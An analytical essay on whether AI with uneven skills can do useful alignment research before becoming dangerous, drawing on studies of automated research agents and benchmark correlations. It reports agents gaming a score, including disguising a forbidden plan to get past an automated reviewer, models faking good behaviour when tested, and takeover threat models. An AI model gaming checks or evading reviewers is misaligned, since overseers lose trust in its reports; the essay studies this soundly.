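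Automation can eventually remove the weak links in these models. Jones and Tonetti let AI automate the production of ideas too, so automation leads to more ideas, which lead to more automation. If machines keep improving as they have in the past, incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than they would be at constant growth. If machines everywhere improve as fast as in the computer industry, growth explodes before 2060, once the last weak links disappear. It doesn't explode if some essential tasks always need people.

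Jones (2026) adds in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links may speed up AI's risks while slowing its benefits, because damaging one link can do a lot of harm. His example is someone using an AI that is superhuman at software engineering to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. If he is right, usefulness roughly follows the weakest-link rule and danger roughly follows the any-one rule, which is the worst combination for finding a band of useful but manageable systems. However, a fragile target makes an attack more damaging without necessarily making it easier. Someone attacking a bank's network may still need to get through dozens of steps, as in AISI's simulated attacks.

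### Can better thinking replace experiments?

AI research needs computing power for experiments as well as skill. An AI with excellent ideas but few computers might make up for the shortage by choosing its experiments carefully, or it might have to wait for results just as a weaker researcher would.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to test which is true using data on staff, pay and computing power at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They assumed that each company buys the cheapest mix of researchers and computing power for the research it wants to do. When computing power becomes cheaper relative to salaries, a company uses more of it per employee, and they can estimate the elasticity of substitution from the size of this response.

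They did the calculation in two ways and got opposite answers. The first gave an elasticity of 2.58, which means researchers and computing power replace each other easily. The second gave −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that neither can replace the other at all.

The first calculation counts raw computing power, while the second counts experiments close to the size of the company's largest models, which have grown enormously. A hypothetical company shows how the same purchases can support both answers.

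| | Earlier year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher's salary | 100 | 200 |
| Price of one unit of computing | 1 | 0.1 |
| Units needed for one large experiment | 100 | 10,000 |
| Price of one large experiment | 100 | 1,000 |
| Units of computing per researcher | 100 | 6,000 |
| Large experiments per researcher | 1 | 0.6 |

Relative to a salary, a unit of computing became 20 times cheaper, and the company used 60 times as much of it per researcher, which implies an elasticity of about 1.4. A large experiment became five times as expensive relative to a salary, but the company cut the number per researcher by only 40%, which implies an elasticity of about 0.3.

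Which version is right depends on whether small experiments predict what happens in large models. If they do, raw computing power is the better measure, and researchers with good judgement can get a lot out of a small supply. If researchers have to test their ideas near full scale, the number of large experiments they can run limits progress.

The data can't settle this. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. OpenAI reportedly spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company and year. The second calculation uses the same ratio to measure the number of experiments, so it assumes that the number of experiments never changed, and Whitfill and Wu warn that its result could be badly wrong. The staff numbers include people who don't do research, and many of the salaries come from job advertisements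 and similar sources.

The first result is also sensitive to the data and method used. Using only data from 2020 onwards, the estimate falls to 1.49 with a standard error of 0.67, so it could easily be one or less. With a different way of calculating the price of computing, it falls to 0.89. Whitfill and Wu call the results of their checks qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is on the other side of one, the dividing line between substitutes and complements. The second estimate stays between −0.77 and 0.13 in all their checks, although most of those checks share the assumption about the ratio.

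Even a precise estimate would describe only human researchers, because Whitfill and Wu assume that AI did none of the research before 2025. An AI much better than people at designing small, informative experiments might need less computing power than human researchers do.

### What alignment research requires

In an essay on automating alignment research, Carlsmith sets the target of an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), an AI that safely does all the cognitive tasks of alignment research at least as well as top human experts. This is a weakest-link definition because the AI has to do every task that well. He thinks such an AI would be much easier to build than a safe superintelligence, and could then help build one.

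Carlsmith worries most about checking the AI's work. Some alignment research resembles ordinary science, in which people can run an experiment and see whether a prediction holds. Other research is conceptual, such as working out how a future system might fail, choosing an overall strategy, or arguing that a system is safe before anyone can test it. People can check conceptual research only by thinking and arguing, and their record at this is weak, with disagreements in fields such as philosophy lasting for decades. Adding people doesn't necessarily help, and Carlsmith doubts that a giant team of ordinary online gig workers could judge a new piece of string theory, even if someone split the job into small parts.

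Strong empirical skill might make up for this weakness over time. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that building an alignment MVP won't need major conceptual advances that nobody can test. Automated empirical researchers could also run many experiments on ways to check conceptual work, such as having AI systems help people judge an argument, or looking inside a model to see whether it is reasoning honestly. As in the generator argument, one skill would help to produce another. But researchers would have to develop these methods on questions with known answers and then trust them on questions without any. Carlsmith accepts that such tests are harder to run in fields like philosophy, where experts agree less about what good work looks like.

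Redwood Research gives a more detailed list of requirements, for AI systems that would take over virtually all the work of managing AI risk. Besides general ability and the ability to automate AI research, these systems would need to

- handle messy conceptual work
- anticipate safety problems
- make good strategic decisions when feedback is poor or absent
- reason soundly, which Redwood Research calls wisdom or good epistemics.

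They would also have to be trustworthy, and to apply their abilities even to work that nobody can check.

Redwood Research says of this list that an AI doesn't have to be superhuman at every subtask, because its strengths can make up for its weaknesses. It also says that wisdom, conceptual ability and strategic ability are necessary for the handover to go well at all. Both can be true if each of these skills has a minimum level, above which strengths and weaknesses trade off. Redwood Research thinks that errors on difficult questions might make the work perhaps five times slower, as long as the AI reasons about as well as a thoughtful human expert. An AI that works 50 times as fast as people would still be ten times as fast after that slowdown. If the AI is below the minimum in one of these skills, extra speed might only lead it to make bad decisions sooner.

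One unnoticed false assumption can spoil a whole line of work. Suppose an AI runs 200 experiments on whether a training method stops models from deceiving people, and all of them assume that the models can't tell a test from real use. If the models can tell, all 200 results may mislead in the same direction, and running more experiments with the same assumption wouldn't fix that. Redwood Research treats this as a central problem, because results can be highly misleading when a model recognises a test or fakes good behaviour. Fast coding doesn't make up for failing to anticipate such a problem. Combining several styles of reasoning, which Redwood Research suggests for other hard questions, may give some protection because different approaches are less likely to share a mistake.

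Useful research may also require efficient learning. Redwood Research asks whether an AI would have to learn from as few examples as a top human expert does, and tentatively answers no, because AI can make up for inefficient learning with more data. If AI does need to learn that efficiently, the band of useful but manageable AI may be very narrow. Such an AI could train on far more experience than any person gets in a lifetime, and might soon be superhuman in most fields.

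Whether AI can do useful research before it can take over also depends on which skills each requires. Carlsmith expects any AI that could cause a loss of control to be capable of top-level alignment research too, partly because a rogue AI would eventually have to align its own successors. On this view, takeover requires every skill that research does, so under the weakest-link rule AI becomes useful first. Redwood Research also thinks this order is likely, but isn't sure that a takeover requires everything that fully automated safety research does. A rogue AI might take over without the conceptual skills that make alignment research hard, either by solving its alignment problem later or by using weaker successors that it could already control.

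### Assisting people and replacing them

Suppose an alignment project takes one person 100 days: 40 for coding, 30 for running and analysing experiments, 20 for deciding what to test and 10 for checking the conclusions. An AI is ten times as fast as the person at the first two jobs and useless at the others. With its help the project takes 37 days, a speed-up of 2.7 times. The AI saves 36 days on coding and 27 on analysis, and it would still save the 36 days if it could only code. The additive rule therefore describes an assistant fairly well, up to the limit set by Amdahl's law. If the person has to spend an extra 15 days checking the AI's work, the project takes 52 days and the speed-up falls to 1.9 times.

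Without the person, the AI finishes its part in a week, but nobody decides what to test or notices a false conclusion. Its coding speed then helps very little, and the weakest-link rule describes the case much better.

Most real arrangements lie between these two, and each remaining gap matters more as the others close. Halving the time spent on checking saves 5 days, which is 5% of the original project but 26% of a project in which AI already does everything else ten times as fast. In Kremer's model too, fixing the last weak task adds the most value.

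How much of the work AI must do depends on how much people need to speed it up. To make a project three times as fast, AI must take over at least two-thirds of the work. For ten times the speed it must take over at least 90%, and for fifty times at least 98%. An AI with several serious gaps can meet the first target, but the last requires an AI with almost no gaps.

Redwood Research suggests that people could supply a missing skill at first, for instance by making strategic decisions until later AI systems can. It expects human work to become too slow eventually. It also says that after a full handover, people would be in trouble if the AI were seriously misaligned. Fully autonomous researchers of this kind aren't manageable, so they fall outside the band whatever their skills. Systems inside the band work under human control, and people can fill some of the gaps, so the softer rule for usefulness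 is more realistic for them.

Amdahl's law justifies less optimism than an additive rule. If danger follows the weakest-link rule and usefulness is a simple sum, some system is always both useful and manageable. Under Amdahl's law, however, if a developer keeps an AI weak at a skill that makes up 20% of alignment research, and people do that part at their usual speed, improving the AI's other skills can't speed up the work more than fivefold. That may be plenty if capability research speeds up only threefold, but too little if it speeds up twentyfold. Carlsmith expects the difficulty of checking AI's work to slow capability research too, but capability researchers have many more numerical scores to aim at, so people may need to do a smaller share of that work.

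## What happens when AI systems with uneven skills are put to research?

In two experiments published in the summer of 2026, agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked on research tasks. They clearly failed in one experiment and beat experienced human researchers in the other. The agents had the same skills in both cases, so the difference probably comes from what the tasks required.

### Two rejected papers

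*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One question was about the personas a language model can adopt, and the other was how to detect when the data given to a model for tables has drifted from what the model was built for. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model usage, rented processors and full internet access, but couldn't look up the answers because the papers weren't yet published. Researchers who had written the papers graded the results as if they were reviewing for the conference.

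The agents did all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing rented machines that kept crashing. People intervened only to fix a bug in the software that ran the agents, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. The graders still scored the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The graders thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and close to their own early ones, but the agents did poorly once those ideas failed. The agent working on data drift tried six approaches to building a detector and dropped them all within 14 hours, with 110 hours left. It then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist, which its grader called "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts. The other agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both left more than half of their model budget unspent, so a bigger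 budget probably wouldn't have helped.

This looks like the weakest-link rule, with excellent engineering unable to make up for poor decisions about what to test and when to start again. But the team inferred the poor judgement from the same failures it is supposed to explain. Its members also disagree about whether the weakness was a lack of creativity or a tendency to get locked into an early conclusion. No researcher supplied the missing judgement in any run, for instance by sending the agent back to its first ideas after a day, so the experiment can't show that judgement was the only obstacle.

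The agents had outside feedback from AI reviewers, which found many of the faults that human graders found later. The agents' own reviewing system never recommended acceptance. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. If AI reviewers can tell good research from bad, developers could use their verdicts to train agents and perhaps close the gap. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

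Before the runs, Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve collaborators for predictions. Nine of the eleven who answered the question expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of technical errors, so they expected engineering to be the weak link. Anyone who relies on a particular gap in an AI system's skills to keep it manageable is making a similar prediction.

The agents' literature reviews also impressed the graders, who found a few minor results interesting. One was that training a model only on the style of misaligned answers didn't make it misbehave more widely. An additive score would give this work some credit, and a researcher who kept control of the project might have found the same agents very useful.

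A repeat of the data-drift project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software failed in much the same way, although this agent spent its whole $3,000 budget in just over two days. There were five runs in all, two of them pilots. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and the team discloses that some of its core members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. Stronger models have come out since.

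### Ten alignment problems with a score

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to reduce ten known problems in small language models, such as deception, revealing private information, and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief). Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the literature, choose a training method, train the small model for about half an hour, receive a score and try again.

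The agents had to raise a score that combined three to five tests of the same problem. Each test measured how much of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect result the new method had closed. The score was the geometric mean of these figures, which multiplies them together and takes a root, much like Kremer's product. A method that closed 40% of the gap on each of three tests would score 40%. One that closed 80%, 40% and 0% would have the same ordinary average but score zero. The team chose this rule so that agents couldn't neglect any of the tests.

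On all ten problems, the top-scoring method also improved results on a test the agents never saw. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large, and mostly held in simulated conversations of one, three and five turns.

For seven of the ten problems, the team also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. But each person had up to eight hours to write down an idea and never saw a score, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. It does show that many attempts can make up for less insight when the good ones can be identified by score.

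The team also compared 30 new runs that started from the human ideas with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. Both sets did about equally well. Under the weakest-link rule, the human ideas should have helped if choosing a direction had been the agents' weak link on these problems. However, all the agents read a survey of published methods, so even those without a human idea had a lot of human guidance.

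The agents didn't need much originality either. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that builds on earlier published work. This convergence could be a bigger problem across a whole field than in one project. Bazzichi and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Hao and others, in which scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, while the range of topics shrank by 4.6%. People who adopt AI may already have been more productive, so AI may not explain the whole difference.

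Chen and colleagues also tried using a weaker model to align a stronger one, which is closer to what developers will need. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, which ended with an alignment score of 65%. The released version, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. Both scores cover only the same ten problems.

### What a score leaves out

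People made many of the important judgements in these experiments before the agents started. They decided which ten problems mattered, chose and validated the tests, and set the rules about what data an agent could use. People can supply judgement in advance for some problems, but the agents' success doesn't show that alignment research can do without it.

That is only possible once somebody knows about a problem and can measure it. Chen and colleagues point out that agents have nothing to optimise when a problem is new or too rare to have a test. Some problems may appear only after a model has worked by itself for days, so each attempt could take days instead of half an hour. They also didn't check whether the gains survive further training on other tasks, or whether the methods damage abilities other than mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions. They worry that alignment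 may improve more slowly than capabilities, because feedback on capabilities is easier to get.

A score also gives agents a reason to cheat. The team found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a lucky result, but in some it disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the automated reviewer. None of the methods the team reported came from cheating. Chen and colleagues add that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined agent might tamper with the scoring itself.

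In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues focus on honest mistakes, setting aside sabotage and the possibility that nobody finds a solution. They argue that automated research could produce convincing results with serious errors that neither people nor AI systems notice. Developers would then train the next system, wrongly believing they had aligned it. Bowkis and colleagues don't measure this risk, but the paper on data drift shows how it might happen. Its grader recognised the faulty leap after months of work on the same question, an advantage a reviewer wouldn't have on a question nobody had studied before.

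### What the companies report about their own research

Controlled experiments cover only a few tasks, while AI companies can observe thousands. According to *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI's systems can now carry out, under human direction, well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, agents were doing 3.1 standard workdays of activity for each workday of human labour in OpenAI's research organisation. But over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

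This fits the idea that people fill an AI's gaps. The figure covers only tasks that succeeded, so the gaps were ones that somebody could fill during the work. It doesn't distinguish between correcting a file name and rejecting a hypothesis, so we can't tell from it which skill the AI lacked.

OpenAI also sorted its agents' text by type of work and found that high-level planning made up a minimal share. That suggests people still do most of the planning, but a decision takes far fewer words than the code that carries it out, so agents could do much of the planning even if it makes up little of their text.

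Anthropic measures something slightly different, the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads". According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude leads a task when it can complete most of it from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. The share rose from less than 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work but wasn't fully autonomous in any of it.

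A large share may not mean a large speed-up. Suppose the 26% is a share of working time, this work now takes people no time, and everything else takes as long as before. By Amdahl's law, research would then be only 1.35 times as fast. The real gain could be larger because Claude also helps with the rest, or smaller because people have to supervise it. The index measures who does the work, so it can't rule out that a weak skill still limits the speed of research.

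Both companies compiled these figures from their own records, and both benefit from appearing to be ahead. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the evidence on automated AI research as almost entirely dependent on patchy, voluntary releases by companies.

Surveys of staff are no more reliable. In March 2026, 130 of Anthropic's research staff estimated how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview than without AI, and the median estimate was about four times as much. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the true figure was probably lower. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed a different staff survey from Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded that the results provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of the small sample and the framing of the questions.

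Anthropic also reported that, in a sample week in July, safety work used about 6% of its computing power for AI research and about 12% of the part that AI drove. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* notes that Anthropic counted work that helped safety and capabilities equally as capability work, so the true share may be higher. Even so, most of the AI labour at Anthropic went to advancing capabilities, which Carlsmith worries will outpace safety.

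### When checking becomes the slow step

When AI speeds up one step of software development much more than the others, a slower step can become a bottleneck. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Human review has become a new bottleneck. An automated reviewer helps, but Anthropic estimates that it would have caught only about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chat service.

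In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) model work as a sequence of steps that must all succeed, a weakest-link rule. In their model, AI can do several neighbouring steps as a chain, and a person checks only the final output. The number of checks therefore depends on how many steps the AI does well and whether those steps are next to each other.

Suppose an AI does three steps, each check takes a person one hour, and the AI starts again whenever a check finds a mistake. The table shows the average number of hours a person spends checking.

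| Chance that the AI gets a step right | One check after all three steps | A check after each step |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.4 hours | 3.3 hours |
| 70% | 2.9 hours | 4.3 hours |
| 50% | 8 hours | 6 hours |

If human steps separate the three AI steps, only the last column is available. A reliable AI is then much less useful, even though its skills are the same. The arrangement doesn't matter for an unreliable AI, because frequent checks take less work anyway. Better reliability can therefore make little difference until longer chains become worthwhile, and then a large one.

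Demirer and colleagues find some support for this in data on business processes and occupations. Among workflows with the same share of steps that suit AI, those where these steps are more scattered use AI for fewer of them. The occupation data didn't record the order of the steps, so the team had a language model generate it. But they found the same pattern in processes that practitioners had put in order.

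The model also predicts that firms will sometimes give AI a step that people do better, to avoid interrupting a chain. That may be sensible for a routine report, where mistakes are usually visible at the end. It is riskier in research, because a poor choice of data early on may not be visible in a well-written conclusion. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues worked in one very long chain, from the question to the finished paper, and the graders found hand-picked examples and conclusions that the evidence didn't support.

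### Tasks with a clear test and tasks that need judgement

There is fairly broad evidence that AI does well on research with a clear test. Anthropic gives each new model the same task of speeding up the code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. In another project, agents looked for ways for a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. In 800 hours of combined work, they closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best, while two researchers closed 23% in about a week. The method didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, as they had for the ten alignment problems.

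Systems with weak judgement still got good results on these tasks, so good judgement may not be required once people have set up a reliable test. This is encouraging for anyone looking for a range of useful but manageable systems, at least for alignment research that people can turn into such tests.

The evidence on tasks that need judgement consists of two papers graded by experts, one repeat run and a small test at Anthropic. For the test, Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had gone off course, and asked various models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But in 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the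 time. If four in five of a researcher's choices are strong, a model would improve on only about 29% of all the researcher's choices. This estimate also assumes that Claude judges its own models' suggestions fairly.

Judgement seems to be a weak skill that is improving, but it isn't clear how much it limits research overall. Anthropic argues that most progress in AI is incremental, and that people can set the direction while Claude does the rest. If setting the direction is 5% of the work and people do it at their usual speed, research could still go up to 20 times as fast. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much AI development depends on open-ended questions like theirs. Alignment research may depend on them more, since it includes working out how future systems might fail. Both graded papers asked empirical questions, so this small body of evidence doesn't cover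 the conceptual work that Carlsmith considers hardest to check.

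## How much does the rule matter if capabilities rise together?

The rules for combining skills give different results only for systems with uneven skills. If one number, such as general ability, determined every skill, each rule would set a threshold on that number, and the rules would differ only in how high they set it.

That can still be a large disagreement. System B scores 9 for experiment work, 7 for research judgement, and 2 each for persuasion and network intrusion. Suppose every threshold is 6 and B gains one point a year in every skill, so the gaps between its skills never change.

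| Event | When |
|---|---|
| The highest skill reaches 6 (any-one danger) | 3 years ago |
| Both research skills reach 6 (useful) | 1 year ago |
| The average reaches 6 (additive danger) | in 1 year |
| The lowest skill reaches 6 (weakest-link danger) | in 4 years |

B's skills rise in perfect step, yet B is both useful and manageable for five years under the weakest-link rule, two under the additive rule and none under the any-one rule. If all four skills had equal scores, the four events would happen at the same time. So the rule matters to the extent that skills cross their thresholds at different times, which can happen even if they improve together.

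### The first skill to arrive and the last

Suppose that five skills each cross their danger threshold at an independent random time over the next ten years, with every moment equally likely. On average, the five crossings divide the decade into six equal parts, so the first comes after 1.7 years and the last after 8.3. If any one skill is enough to create danger, danger starts at the first crossing. Under the weakest-link rule, which requires all five skills, it starts at the last crossing, 6.7 years later on average. If the five skills cross together, danger starts at the same time under both rules, after five years on average.

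If the skills never fall and share a threshold, their average reaches it sometime between when the first skill crosses it and when the last one does. The exact time depends on how far the early skills have risen by then.

Real skills probably lie between the independent case and the simultaneous one. In the next table, the crossing dates are assumed to follow a bell curve with the same spread as before, and the correlation between them varies. At a correlation of 0, one skill's date gives no information about another's, and at 1, all the skills cross together.

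| Correlation between crossing dates | Average time from first to last crossing |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6.7 years |
| 0.5 | 4.7 years |
| 0.75 | 3.4 years |
| 0.9 | 2.1 years |
| 1 | 0 |

The time is proportional to the square root of one minus the correlation, so even a correlation of 0.75 only halves it. The choice of rule matters unless the correlation is very high.

The period in which a system is useful but manageable is shorter than these figures. Suppose that danger needs all five skills and useful research needs two of them, with the same thresholds. If the skills cross their thresholds independently, the system becomes useful after 6.7 years on average and dangerous after 8.3, a gap of 1.7 years. In two cases out of five there is no gap, because the last skill to arrive is one of the two that research needs. With a correlation of 0.75, the average gap falls to less than a year. Under the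 any-one rule, the system becomes dangerous about five years before it becomes useful.

Researchers can measure whether AI models that do well on one test also do well on others, but they can't measure the correlation between the dates when skills cross their thresholds. Each skill crosses its threshold only once, and nobody knows exactly where the thresholds are.

### One general ability or several?

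*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible. This sum, the first component, accounts for about half of the variation. All its main weights are positive, so models that do well on one test tend to do well on the rest. The second component accounts for much less. Models score high on it if they are good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic's Claude models score highest, which is why the paper calls it "Claudiness".

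Other studies find a larger general component. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a single factor that explains 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten tests. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, gets 90% from 19 models and five tests, and gives 40–60% as the usual figure for people who take a range of cognitive tests. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, gets 79.4% from twelve tests and 96 model configurations, some of which are the same model at different reasoning settings. Zhu and the study of 156 models both took their scores from the company Artificial Analysis, so their results are not independent.

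Epoch AI finds a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of tests, and 0.68 when the tests come from different categories, such as mathematics and coding. Part of this agreement comes from comparing models released years apart, which Epoch AI warns will rank in the same order on almost any test.

Krakauer and Zhu therefore subtracted the part of each score that a model's release date would predict. Krakauer's figure fell from 90% to 77%. Zhu's general factor fell from 74.5% to 59.6% of the tests' shared variance, but the margin of error on this drop is wide enough that the true change could be zero.

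The adjusted figure is better for judging whether a developer could find a system today that is good at research and poor at everything dangerous, because it compares models of about the same age. The unadjusted figure, which keeps the trend, is better for estimating arrival times, since those depend on whether skills improve together over the years.

Neither figure measures the size of the gaps between skills. Krakauer and Zhu first rescale every test to the same average and spread, which removes any difference between the models' typical level in one skill and in another. Suppose three models score 7, 8 and 9 in programming and 1, 2 and 3 in planning. The correlation is perfect and one factor explains all the variation, yet each model is six points worse at planning. A strong general factor is therefore compatible with system B, and with a gap of several years between the first crossing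 and the last.

The tests also leave out many of the skills that could make AI dangerous. Krakauer's five cover general knowledge, mathematics, science and coding. Zhu's twelve add skills such as following instructions, finding information in long texts and doing professional work. Neither set covers persuasion or evading a security team. Irregular's hacking tests do cover evasion, and GPT-6 Astra was barely better at it than GPT-5.6 Sol, although its other scores rose. This compares only two models, but it suggests that dangerous skills don't always rise together.

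A single average loses some information even within ordinary tests. Zhu hid the scores on each of four tests of professional and agentic work and predicted them from the remaining tests. A three-factor summary explained 81% of the variation in the hidden scores, compared with 77% for a single average. The advantage was small, and it reversed with methods based on decision trees, which fitted the data less well.

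Skills may be becoming less correlated across models. On four tests, Krakauer's general component explained 92% of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64% among those released after September 2024, when models trained to reason at length arrived. The later group contains only four models, though, and Krakauer treats the change as provisional.

AI capabilities look more even in tests on ordinary job tasks. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, asked experienced workers to judge how 41 models did on more than 6,000 kinds of work task. A response succeeded if the worker thought a manager would accept it without edits. Average success rates ranged from 49.8% in legal work to 69.0% in written tasks in installation, maintenance and repair. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the best models' success rate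 rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% by the third quarter of 2025. The models improved by similar amounts on short and long tasks.

Mertens and colleagues call this a rising tide, in contrast to waves that crash over a few tasks at a time. However, they kept only tasks that GPT-4 estimated a language model could speed up enough to save at least 10% of the time needed, which excluded the work where AI was likely to be weakest. An average over a job family can also hide large differences between the skills within it.

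### How large are the gaps?

Morris and colleagues propose a *jaggedness index* that measures how unevenly one model performs across tests. For each test, they subtract the average human score from the model's score and divide by the human standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's scores vary. They cap the results at 3 and −3 so that one extreme score doesn't dominate. The index is the standard deviation of these capped numbers. It is zero for a system that is the same distance above people on every test, or the same distance below.

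They illustrate the method with two of Google's models and two tests, the AIME mathematics competition and the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1.

| | Mathematics | Visual puzzles | Average | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

With two tests, the index is half the difference between the scores. It fell because Gemini 3 Pro improved much more on the puzzles, where its predecessor had scored below the human average. Morris and colleagues stress that they use the numbers only to illustrate the method and don't endorse these tests. Two tests are too few to show whether Google's models are getting smoother in general, let alone AI as a whole.

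The index can also fall because models reach the maximum score on a test. On the same human data, perfect scores would be 2.50 for mathematics and 1.57 for the puzzles, which gives an index of 0.47. Every model with perfect scores on both tests gets this value, however different its real abilities are. The cap has a similar effect, because it treats a system that is four standard deviations above people at planning and ten above them at hacking as equally good at both. This is misleading if the danger threshold for planning is six standard deviations.

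A single index also doesn't show which skills are weak. System B and a system with the opposite profile, scoring 2 on each research skill, 7 on persuasion and 9 on intrusion, have the same spread of scores, but only B is useful for research. Morris and colleagues suggest tracking a system's floor as well as its spikes, which would work for both the weakest-link rule and the any-one rule.

### Will the gaps last?

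Toner gives two more reasons to expect lasting unevenness, besides the lack of a clear training signal for some tasks and knowledge that doesn't fit into a prompt. First, some settings have opponents. Scientists who use AI in their own work all want it to succeed, while an army's adversaries have strong reason to mislead its AI. Second, a lot of work that looks purely intellectual has a physical side. Her husband is a chemist who builds and rebuilds some of his equipment, and she finds it hard to imagine that an AI without hands-on experience could advise him over video as well as a scientist with decades in the laboratory could.

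Toner's argument allows for AI eventually surpassing people at most or all things. She is more interested in the order in which abilities arrive and the time between them, which also determine how much the weakest-link and additive rules differ.

Her reasons affect research and dangerous activities differently. Alignment research is cooperative and mostly takes place on computers, so opponents and physical work should hold back an AI that is trying to seize power more than one that is helping researchers. That makes a period of useful but manageable AI more likely. The lack of a training signal sometimes has the opposite effect. An attempt to break into a computer either works or fails, so hacking is easy to practise, but nobody has a reliable score for conceptual work on alignment.

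The opposing view is that this unevenness is temporary. As examples of this view, Toner cites people who expect "drop-in remote workers", AI systems that can do everything a remote employee does, and a chart by Leopold Aschenbrenner that shows AI rising along one line from preschooler to smart high-school student to automated AI researcher. Morris and colleagues expect the unevenness to last, but acknowledge that a sufficiently advanced AI might teach itself whatever it is bad at, as in the argument that skill at AI research can generate the other skills.

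Epoch AI's essay on Claudiness describes two possible worlds that bear on this disagreement. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on everything, so improving it improves every skill. In a "contingent" world, developers have to work on each ability separately, and scores rise together because customers want models that can do many things and developers pay to build them. Test scores would look roughly the same in both worlds.

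Epoch AI treats the Claude component as a bit of evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding, and its models didn't become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a side effect. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data is stronger evidence, though training on that data might also improve other skills.

The choice of rule matters little in the deep world, where an AI that becomes good enough at research also becomes good at persuasion and hacking, whether or not anyone wants it to. It matters a great deal in the contingent world, where a dangerous skill that nobody pays for could lag for years. But customers do pay for some dangerous skills, such as finding flaws in software, so a lack of demand would protect people only from the others.

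### When the last missing skill arrives

If danger follows the weakest-link rule, a gap delays it, but the other skills keep growing in the meantime. In the example of five independent crossings, if each skill gains a point a year after reaching its threshold of 6, the others are on average at about 7.7, 9.3, 11 and 12.7 when the last one gets to 6. If all five had crossed together, the system would have become dangerous 3.3 years earlier on average, but with every skill at only 6.

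A strict minimum assigns both systems a danger of 6. It also treats system C, with scores of 9, 9, 6 and 6, as no more dangerous than a system that scores 6 on everything, which seems wrong. More plausibly, the weakest skill determines whether a catastrophe is possible at all, and the others affect how likely an attempt is to succeed and how much harm it does.

Suppose a plan has four independent steps, so its chance of success is the product of the chances for each step, as in Kremer's model. An AI improves from a 10% to a 90% chance of success on its weakest step. If its chance on each of the other three is 60%, the whole plan goes from a 2% to a 19% chance of success. If its chance on each of them is 95%, the plan goes from 9% to 77%. The same improvement adds about four times as much danger when the AI's other skills are already strong.

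Mertens and colleagues found broad, steady progress, but they graded separate responses, not plans with many steps, so danger could still rise suddenly.

An older version of this argument concerns AI that replaces people at work. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence) considers a system that needs a minimum level of every skill to take over a job. By the time it reaches the last minimum, it will be far better than people at some of the other skills. A self-driving car that is safe enough for every road might already be much better than human drivers at noticing bicycles, so bicycle safety could improve abruptly when such cars became common.

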